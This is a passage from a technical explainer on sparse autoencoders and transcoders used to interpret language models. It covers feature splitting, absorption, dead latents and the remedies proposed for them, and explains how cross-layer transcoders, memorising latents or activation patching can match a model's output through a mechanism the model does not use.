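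ClassifSAE should still be expected to find only concepts that help predict the class. If a model also represented something about a review's writer that didn't affect its classification of the review, the label loss would not favor keeping that information among the task latents. The reconstruction term might preserve it in other latents, but Le Bail and colleagues discard those before evaluating the dictionary.

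AlignSAE keeps its 10,000 free latents, so in principle it could discover concepts that nobody named. However, the decorrelation loss penalises any free latent whose activity correlates with a slot's. Yang and colleagues note that real concepts are often correlated, such as a person's employer and the city where they work. In Marks and colleagues' biographies, gender and profession were perfectly correlated. If an AlignSAE were trained on those biographies with slots for profession, the loss would penalise a separate latent for gender, which is what Marks and colleagues needed to find.

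## Feature splitting, absorption and dead latents under each objective

When no label ties a latent to a concept, the training loss and the sparsity constraint determine how the latents divide up what the model represents. This division can go wrong through splitting, absorption or dead latents. These problems have different causes, so an output loss or a label loss can fix one without fixing the others.

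### Why one feature becomes several latents

Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along one direction and adds a small component for letter case. The activation is (1, 0.2) for a word with a capital "L" and (1, −0.2) for a word with a lowercase "l". A single latent pointing along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each word. Two latents, pointing along (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), leave no error, and only one of them is active on each word. A dictionary with spare latents will therefore split the feature into these two nearly parallel directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

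A larger dictionary can always split features more finely. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by densely covering all directions, but would reveal nothing about the model.

Splitting can also happen when one latent represents a combination of features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity constraint therefore favours the nine, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

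In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would settle on one complete set of basic units. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and measured how reconstruction error changed when they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that lowered the error added information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised it carried information the smaller SAE already had, which was then counted twice.

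A cosine similarity of about 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match that close in the smallest one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So small dictionaries miss some features. But other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

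To see what such latents consist of, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more general ones. For example, it rebuilt the Albert Einstein direction from directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". A language model given only descriptions of the general directions picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

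The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model could also have a feature for Einstein that happens to lie near its features for science and Germany. The experiment shows that many latents in large dictionaries can be described as combinations, but it does not establish which description the model uses. Either way, dictionary size changes which units a researcher finds, and reconstruction error can't identify the right size because it kept falling up to the largest SAE.

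### How a "snake" latent absorbs "starts with S"

Splitting usually leaves latents that are easy to recognise. Absorption is more misleading because a latent seems to represent a general concept but has exceptions that are hard to guess.

If the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "snake" as (0, 1), then the activation for "sun" is (1, 0), and the activation for "snake" is (1, 1) because "snake" also starts with S. A dictionary can keep the two features separate, or it can merge the first direction into the second, so that the snake latent points along (1, 1). In that case, the S latent needs encoder weights of (1, −1), which switch it off on "snake".

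| Dictionary | Word | S latent | Snake latent | Reconstruction | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | sun | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Separate | snake | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Merged | sun | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Merged | snake | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the merged one uses one latent on "snake" instead of two. This lets another latent be active under TopK and lowers the loss under an L1 penalty.

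Chanin and colleagues proved this in 2024 for any degree of merging. They let $\delta$ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully merged), gave the general latent the encoder weights $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and gave the specific latent the direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the expected L1 penalty from the two latents is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. If 5% of words are "snake" and another 20% start with S, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

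Small SAEs trained on synthetic data with four known features recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAEs merged the two. The effect was weaker when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. In that case, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both. BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, also merged the two features.

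The same thing happened with the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B, which was active in place of the main S latent. Its cosine similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter. Once Chanin and colleagues had taken the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect.

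Their absorption rate counts cases like this. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly but all the main letter latents miss it. One other latent must also point at least slightly along the probe's direction, and removing it must affect the spelling answer much more than removing any other latent. The rate leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent stays weakly active, so it probably underestimates absorption. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it.

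### Why dead latents stay dead

A dead latent is a failure of the training process. Leaving out the sparsity term, the gradients of the squared error for one latent's direction $d_i$ and encoder weights $w_i$ are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat x), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,g_i\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)\,x$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not. An inactive latent has $z_i = 0$ and $g_i = 0$, so both gradients are zero. This is harmless if the latent is active on some other token. If it is inactive on all of them, its weights never change again, however useful its direction might have become.

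Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At a few points during training, they gave these latents new weights that pointed towards activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. This works, but it interrupts training and someone has to choose when to do it.

Gao and colleagues replaced resampling with an auxiliary loss. For each token, they take the error $e = x - \hat x$ that the active latents leave, and rebuild it using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest values before the TopK cutoff. Calling that second reconstruction $\hat e$, the full loss is

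$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\|e-\hat e\|_2^2$$

Suppose a dead latent has a value of 0.5 on some token where the cutoff is 0.8, and the leftover error has length 2 along the latent's direction. The ordinary loss is computed with the value set to 0, so it gives the latent no gradient. The auxiliary loss uses 0.5 where 2 would be right, so its gradient raises the value. After enough steps the value passes 0.8 and the latent enters the ordinary code. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) specifies that its version holds the leftover error fixed when computing the gradient, so the auxiliary loss doesn't change the active latents to make their error easier to rebuild.

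In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an earlier Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. When they used the auxiliary loss and initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction, only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. The auxiliary loss increased computation by about 10%.

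Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prevent dead latents without an extra loss. They found that in ordinary SAEs, the dot product of a latent's encoder weights and its dictionary direction tends to be either high or close to zero, and that latents with low values seem to be artefacts. Their method forces this dot product to equal 1 for every latent. At 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs, and almost none were in SAEs trained with this method. The SAEs trained with this method also reconstructed their inputs better and were more consistent across random seeds.

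However, aligned training does not rule out absorption. In the merged dictionary above, the S latent has encoder weights (1, −1) and direction (1, 0), and the snake latent has encoder weights (0, 1) and direction (1, 1), so the dot product of encoder weights and direction is 1 for each latent.

### Making absorption cost something

L1 and TopK both measure sparsity one token at a time, and on the token "snake" the merged code is sparser. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a loss has to compare tokens to detect the problem. They add a penalty on the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values across a batch.

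For example, in a batch of four ordinary S words and one "snake", with every dictionary direction scaled to length 1, the merged snake latent has a value of 1.41.

| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2.24 + 1 = 3.24 |
| Merged | 4 + 1.41 = 5.41 | 2 + 1.41 = 3.41 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the merged dictionary, and the batch penalty is lower for the separate one. The full method also multiplies the batch penalty by the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, so this penalty is zero for latents at right angles to their nearest neighbour.

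The preference depends on how common the words are. If "snake" appeared as often as all other S words combined, the two batch penalties would be equal. Jin and colleagues give a condition under which their penalty discourages merging. The condition held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

They compared their method with two others on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. OrtSAE penalises similar dictionary directions. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If a small group has no snake latent, switching off its S latent on "snake" would make its reconstruction worse, which is probably why nesting reduces absorption. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, with about 100 active per token, and the figures are averages over five runs.

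| Method | Absorption rate | Similarity to nearest neighbour | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The KL score is 1 when the model's output does not change and 0 when the output is as bad as after zeroing the activation. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because Matryoshka SAEs lose fidelity. Here the loss was small, about 6% more KL divergence than BatchTopK, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the best SCR and TPP scores. The absorption confidence intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so their order is uncertain. Pushing directions apart may also leave more latents dead, since 4.6% were dead in OrtSAE and 0.9% in C²R, against 0.06% in BatchTopK.

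In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve a fifth of the latents for general content and add a loss that trains these latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens of one text and differently between texts. Classifiers trained on the resulting codes identified a passage's subject better than classifiers trained on BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE codes, and were little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. The added loss should help with a concept like "biology", which lasts for a whole passage, but it doesn't encourage a "starts with S" latent to stay active on "snake", because the next word probably starts with another letter.

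### What an output loss changes

An output loss removes one reason for splitting. In the "starts with L" example, if upper and lower case make no difference to the model's output, one latent along (1, 0) gives a KL divergence of zero, and a second latent can't reduce it further. If case does affect the next token, the output loss also favours the split, which then reflects a distinction the model uses.

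The output loss has no such effect on absorption. The separate and merged dictionaries give identical reconstructions, so the rest of the model computes the same thing from both, and the KL divergence and later-layer errors are equal. Only the sparsity term differs, and it is still lower for the merged dictionary. The same holds for "blue square" latents if they reconstruct the activation as accurately as separate latents would.

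Training on the output loss also doesn't make dead latents easier to revive, because the gradient from the output reaches a latent's weights through the same factors $z_i$ and $g_i$, which are zero for a latent that is never active. Adding the auxiliary loss would help, but it trains dead latents to reduce squared error at the SAE's own layer. In a purely end-to-end SAE, this would pull some of them towards directions that don't help reduce the output loss.

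### What a label can hold in place

A label loss can prevent absorption if it reads the code rather than the reconstruction, because absorption changes the code but leaves the reconstruction the same. Suppose AlignSAE had one slot for each letter of the alphabet and a label weight of 1. On "snake", if the S slot is at 1 and the others are at 0, the correct label gets a probability of 9.8% and the loss is 2.32. If the S slot is silent, all 26 slots are equal and the loss is 3.26. Keeping the S slot active therefore lowers the label loss by 0.94, while merging would lower the L1 penalty by less than 0.1 at an L1 weight of 0.1, so the slot would stay on.

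This protection covers only labeled concepts. The snake latent could still absorb "animal" or "noun", and other latents could split as before. AlignSAE has one latent per relation, but this isn't evidence that its 10,000 free latents split or absorb less.

A classifier that sums several latents does even less to prevent absorption, because it can give the snake latent its own weight for the letter S and make the same predictions from the merged code. ClassifSAE uses such a classifier, and its activation-rate penalty favours splitting broad classes.

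### Two findings that seem to conflict

Braun and colleagues found less crowded directions in end-to-end SAEs than in local ones, which suggests less splitting. Karvonen found worse absorption scores in SAEs trained with an output loss throughout. If both problems came from the same cause, one of these results would have to be misleading. But the two comparisons differ in almost every respect:

| | Less crowded directions | Worse absorption |
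|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
| Latents | 46,080 | About 65,000 |
| Sparsity constraint | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Loss | KL, with or without errors at later layers | KL plus squared error at the SAE's own layer |
| SAEs matched on | Cross-entropy increase | Number of active latents |
| Measure | Similarity to the nearest direction | First-letter absorption |

The difference in measures probably matters most. In the table of remedies, OrtSAE's directions are much less crowded than the Matryoshka SAE's, but its absorption rate is more than twice as high. Jin and colleagues also applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours. Absorption fell to 0.026, but the dictionary became more crowded, with the average similarity to the nearest neighbour rising to 0.566.

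In the case of "short", the absorbing latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, because most of its direction represented the word itself. Thousands of latents like it would hardly raise a dictionary's average similarity. An end-to-end SAE can therefore have well-separated directions and still have a lot of absorption.

The losses also differ. The squared error in Karvonen's loss still rewards the SAE for splitting features over distinctions that don't affect the output, so the reduction in splitting that Braun and colleagues saw might not appear at all under that loss.

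Sparsity cannot explain Karvonen's result, because the SAEs being compared had the same number of active latents. It could matter in GPT-2 small, where the layer-6 end-to-end SAE had fewer than half as many active latents as the local one. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, so the end-to-end SAE may well have had more absorption than the local one, even though its directions were more spread out. Braun and colleagues published their results before anyone had described absorption.

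This makes the two findings compatible but doesn't explain why an output loss would make absorption worse when the reward for merging is the same under both losses. Perhaps the exact word usually matters more than its first letter for predicting the next token. An output loss would then strengthen the latents for "snake" and "short" but do little to strengthen a general S latent. This guess would be easy to test by scoring absorption on text where spelling matters and on text where it does not.

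Absorption could also depend on the model. With the same BatchTopK method and number of active latents, Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.147 in Llama-3-8B and 0.007 in Qwen3-8B. A result from Gemma-2-2B is therefore weak evidence of how much absorption to expect in GPT-2 small. The best way to settle the matter would be to apply both measures to the same dictionaries.

### Whether fewer live latents are a gain

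Braun and colleagues count having few live latents as an advantage, because an explanation with fewer parts is simpler. An argument in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) supports this view. If a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the surplus latents must either stay unused or duplicate others. An output loss combined with an L1 penalty should also switch off latents that don't affect the output, because their activations only increase the penalty.

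Latents can die even when they are still needed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with many dead latents reconstructed substantially worse, so those latents were not surplus. A low count of live latents could therefore result from the death of either surplus latents or needed ones, and several other factors also affect the count.

Whether end-to-end SAEs had fewer live latents than local ones depends on which SAEs are compared. They had fewer when both types raised the cross-entropy by the same amount. But at a similar L0, the pure end-to-end SAEs had more live latents than the local ones at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000). Only the end-to-end SAEs with the downstream term had fewer in both comparisons at all three layers.

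The learning rate also affects how many latents die. Suppose a latent's highest value on any token is 0.2, and the next update would lower its values by 0.1. The latent survives and can recover. At three times the learning rate, the update lowers them by 0.3, the latent is inactive on every token, and no gradient brings it back. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues found more dead latents when they raised the learning rate, and Gao and colleagues noticed fewer when they let it decay. Braun and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each loss, by the tradeoff between L0 and cross-entropy, so differences in their counts of live latents may reflect the learning rate as well as the loss. Karvonen kept the learning rate constant, which makes that comparison of losses cleaner.

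The number of latents counted as dead also depends on how many tokens the test uses. A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 61% chance of looking dead in Braun and colleagues' 500,000-token test, but almost no chance in Gao and colleagues' 10-million-token test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found on synthetic data that many latents counted as dead in very sparse SAEs still activated occasionally. A latent for a rare but important concept could be wrongly counted as dead in the same way.

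Even among live latents, a few can account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's share of the total activation in hundreds of SAEs. The ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for a median of 7.8%. Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of the activation in their dominant latents, which were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The dominant latents in a sparse dictionary may therefore combine several concepts.

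Leask and colleagues' method could test whether the end-to-end SAE's smaller dictionary leaves out anything the model uses. One would add the local SAE's unmatched latents to the end-to-end SAE and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output on varied text, including tasks that are rare in the training data. If the divergence fell, the smaller dictionary had left out something the model uses, and if it stayed the same, the added latents were not needed for that text.

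## How a dictionary can match the output by a different mechanism

A merged "snake" latent and a separate one can pass exactly the same reconstruction to the rest of the model. A dictionary can also change the computation so that the model reaches the right output through steps the original model does not use. An output loss does not penalise this, because it compares only outputs.

### Many routes to one output

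Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. This gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of which contradict one another.

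The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. However, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. A loss on a language model's whole output distribution should therefore rule out more mechanisms than a loss on one label. It may not rule out all the wrong ones, though, and a sparsity constraint favors any mechanism that uses fewer latents, even a wrong one.

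### A latent that memorises one data point

Olah's toy model shows how this preference can produce a false mechanism. The "model" takes the absolute value of every number in a list, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder reads $x$ and learns to predict $y$. In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. The transcoder learns almost exactly the two latents per number that we would expect from the formula.

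Olah then makes one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly. When it accounts for 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a new latent that contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

This latent activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The latents for the first three numbers rotate so that they no longer activate on $p$. The absolute value function has no special case for $p$, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model did not.

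An example with simple weights shows what the transcoder gains and loses. Only the first three numbers matter here. Let the memorising latent have $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the latent for the first number have encoder weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), with the same pattern for the second and third.

| Input | Correct output | Faithful transcoder | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Correct, 1 active latent | Correct, 1 active latent |
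| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | Correct, 3 active latents | Correct, 1 active latent |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Correct, 2 active latents | (0.5, 0.5, 0), 2 active latents |

The memorising transcoder uses two fewer latents on the repeated point but makes an error when exactly two of the numbers are active. If such inputs are rare in the training data, the reduction in latents can outweigh the error.

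Such a latent forms only if a data point is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether the latent appeared. Dictionaries for language models usually meet both conditions, since web text is full of licences, headers and other passages that recur word for word. The model may well have memorised some of these passages itself, and a latent for one of those would be faithful. Neither the latent's activations nor a low error on ordinary text would show whether the model had memorised the passage.

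### Matching the derivative as well as the value

The two transcoders give the same output on $p$ but respond differently to small changes. In the original function, raising the first number changes only the first output. In the memorising transcoder, it raises all three. The Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input, captures this difference:

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorising}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

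Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Here it would be 6, one for each off-diagonal entry. We might expect the Jacobian to reflect the mechanism because, for a ReLU layer, it is a sum with one term per active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian.

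Computing the full matrices for a real layer would be far too expensive. The same penalty can be estimated, up to a constant, by multiplying both matrices by a random vector $v$ and comparing the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2$$

If every entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, the squared difference in the example is 12 for a quarter of the vectors and 4 for the rest, so its average is again 6. In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

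A transcoder can exploit this penalty with latents that have large weights and a very negative bias. For example, ReLU(100*x* − 99.99) is only 0.01 at *x* = 1, so it adds very little L1 penalty, but its derivative is 100. Such latents can correct the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. Olah reduced the problem by applying a tanh function to the sparsity penalty, which makes it closer to a count of active latents, and also suggests penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

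Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for everything else those neurons do. A transcoder that copied all ten components would be modelling interference. Olah presents the idea as preliminary, and the experiment covers one toy function.

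Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a real transcoder, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with the MLP's Jacobian. The cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents whose encoder and dictionary directions closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. The other latents together reached only about 0.05. The interference that Olah would leave out may account for some of the shortfall, but it does not explain why the two groups of latents differ so much.

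In Llama-3.1-8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied transcoder latents that write to the directions the model uses for addition. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like latents cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents had a strong effect. So the latents that seem least faithful by their derivatives also mattered least in this task. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model represents the concepts that only the latents that aren't neuron-like detect, such as particular word pairs.

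### Two steps rewritten as one

Memorising a data point changes the mechanism within one layer, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also remove a step between layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses CLTs to diagram how a model reaches an answer. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a CLT can represent it once instead of once per layer. In one example, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

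The training loss compares the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ with the true one $y^\ell$ at every layer and adds a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $a_i^\ell$ is a latent's activation, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell$ joins its directions for all the layers it writes to into one long vector.

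*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests CLTs on a network with hand-set weights. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), with each input equal to 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, so *i* is 1 and the statement is true. Removing this neuron breaks the network because nothing else can produce *i*.

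A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the statement true and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone reading the CLT would conclude that the network has two independent single-step circuits, one from the inputs to *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and another from the inputs to *i*. Ordinary transcoders, trained for one layer each, also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the real neuron does.

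The sparsity penalty explains the difference. On the input above, a dictionary with one latent per neuron needs three active latents, for *e*, *g* and *i*. A single CLT latent for the whole combination can write all three values. If it already writes *e* and *g*, adding *i* raises the length of its joined direction from 1.41 to 1.73, an increase of 0.32, while a separate latent for *i* would have a length of 1. The tanh makes further increases in length add even less to the penalty, and under a TopK constraint the extra direction doesn't count toward the limit on active latents.

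One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to another layer is penalized as much as using a new latent. A researcher who tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

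#### Does it happen in language models?

Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Transcoders trained jointly but restricted to one layer each had similar numbers of active latents across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token in CLT diagrams came from latents in the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the influence built up steadily with depth.

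The two kinds of dictionary also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with latents for selling. The verb latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of the 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The CLT had no counterpart to the verb latents, and its diagram suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

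Since the verb latents respond to other texts and affect the output, the CLT probably left out a real step. But nobody knows the true circuit, so the single-layer transcoders may have added structure that the model lacks. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case, in which single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers and the CLT did not. They call the CLT unfaithful here only "to the extent this dynamic is also present in the underlying model".

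In preliminary work on two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). This fits the idea that the latents that write most to later layers are the least faithful, but a feature that the model actually builds up over several layers might not match a single neuron either.

#### Whether a perfect shortcut matters

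In discussion of the toy model, one critic asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, since unfaithfulness matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions. Such inputs are easy to find for the simplest shortcut, in which four latents of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$ each write to *i*. The shortcut matches the network on all 16 original inputs. But if *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1.5, and *c* and *d* are both 1, the network computes *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, while every shortcut latent gives 0.

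A defender of the result replied that two mechanisms can differ even if they give the same output for every input. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both will always get the same answers. The critic's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but too weak for someone who wants to intervene on an intermediate step or know whether a model worked out an answer or looked it up.

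### How much it helps to match every step

Olah points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's mechanism, because it has to predict the model's true state after a single step. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on every layer's output, instead of only the final one, will also limit divergence, but they add that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism.

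In both toy models, a dictionary can meet this constraint and still use the wrong mechanism. The memorising latent gives the right values after the step it replaces. The CLT gives the right values at both layers but traces *i* to the wrong cause. Even a single-layer transcoder could have taken the shortcut, because the residual stream still carries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to the second layer. Four latents reading those inputs could have produced *i* with no more latents active at a time. Matching states rules out many false mechanisms, but not all of them, because different causes can produce the same values.

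Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap in a real model. For a given prompt, they added the CLT's errors back and held the attention patterns fixed, so that every state and the output matched the original model exactly. When they then made the same change in both this version and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

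Transcoders trained only on the final output could produce any values for *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* in the Boolean network, as long as the answer came out right. An end-to-end SAE is safer in one respect, because it can change the input to the model's later layers but not the layers themselves. That still leaves plenty of freedom, since the pure end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues moved later activations far from the originals and learned different directions from different seeds.

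Their downstream reconstruction term restores much of what Olah asks for. If the activations matched exactly after the next layer, they would match in all later layers too, and the reconstruction would have little freedom to differ from the original activations at the SAE's own layer.

In practice the match is approximate. Because the term is an average squared error, it can stay low despite a small error along a direction that the model uses heavily, or a large error on rare text. It also compares only states, so it does not measure whether the latents divide those states as the model does. For an end-to-end SAE, the term therefore does more to preserve the later computation than to ensure that interpretations of individual latents are correct.

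### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way in which optimising for the output can mislead. They study activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace part of an activation with its value from another input. If the output changes accordingly, they usually conclude that the replaced part carries the relevant information. To patch only along a direction $v$ of length 1, from input A into input B, one changes B's activation to

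$$x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although the network never uses this direction to pass on its input. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to the dormant second value.

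An SAE trained to match the output can do the same. Suppose its only latent takes half of the first value and writes it to the second position. For the input 2, the SAE replaces (2, 0, 2) with (0, 1, 0), and the output is still 2. The output loss is zero, and removing the latent drops the output to 0, so the latent looks essential. But the squared reconstruction error is 9, so training on reconstruction would rule out this solution.

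Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification, where the model must choose the right one of two names, it uses a signal about which name came first. They searched for a direction that would reverse this signal when patched, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction for its effect on the output. They ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

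| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, as the toy example predicts, but left nearly all of it in the residual stream. The MLP has many such directions because the next matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input do not affect its output.

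#### The reply

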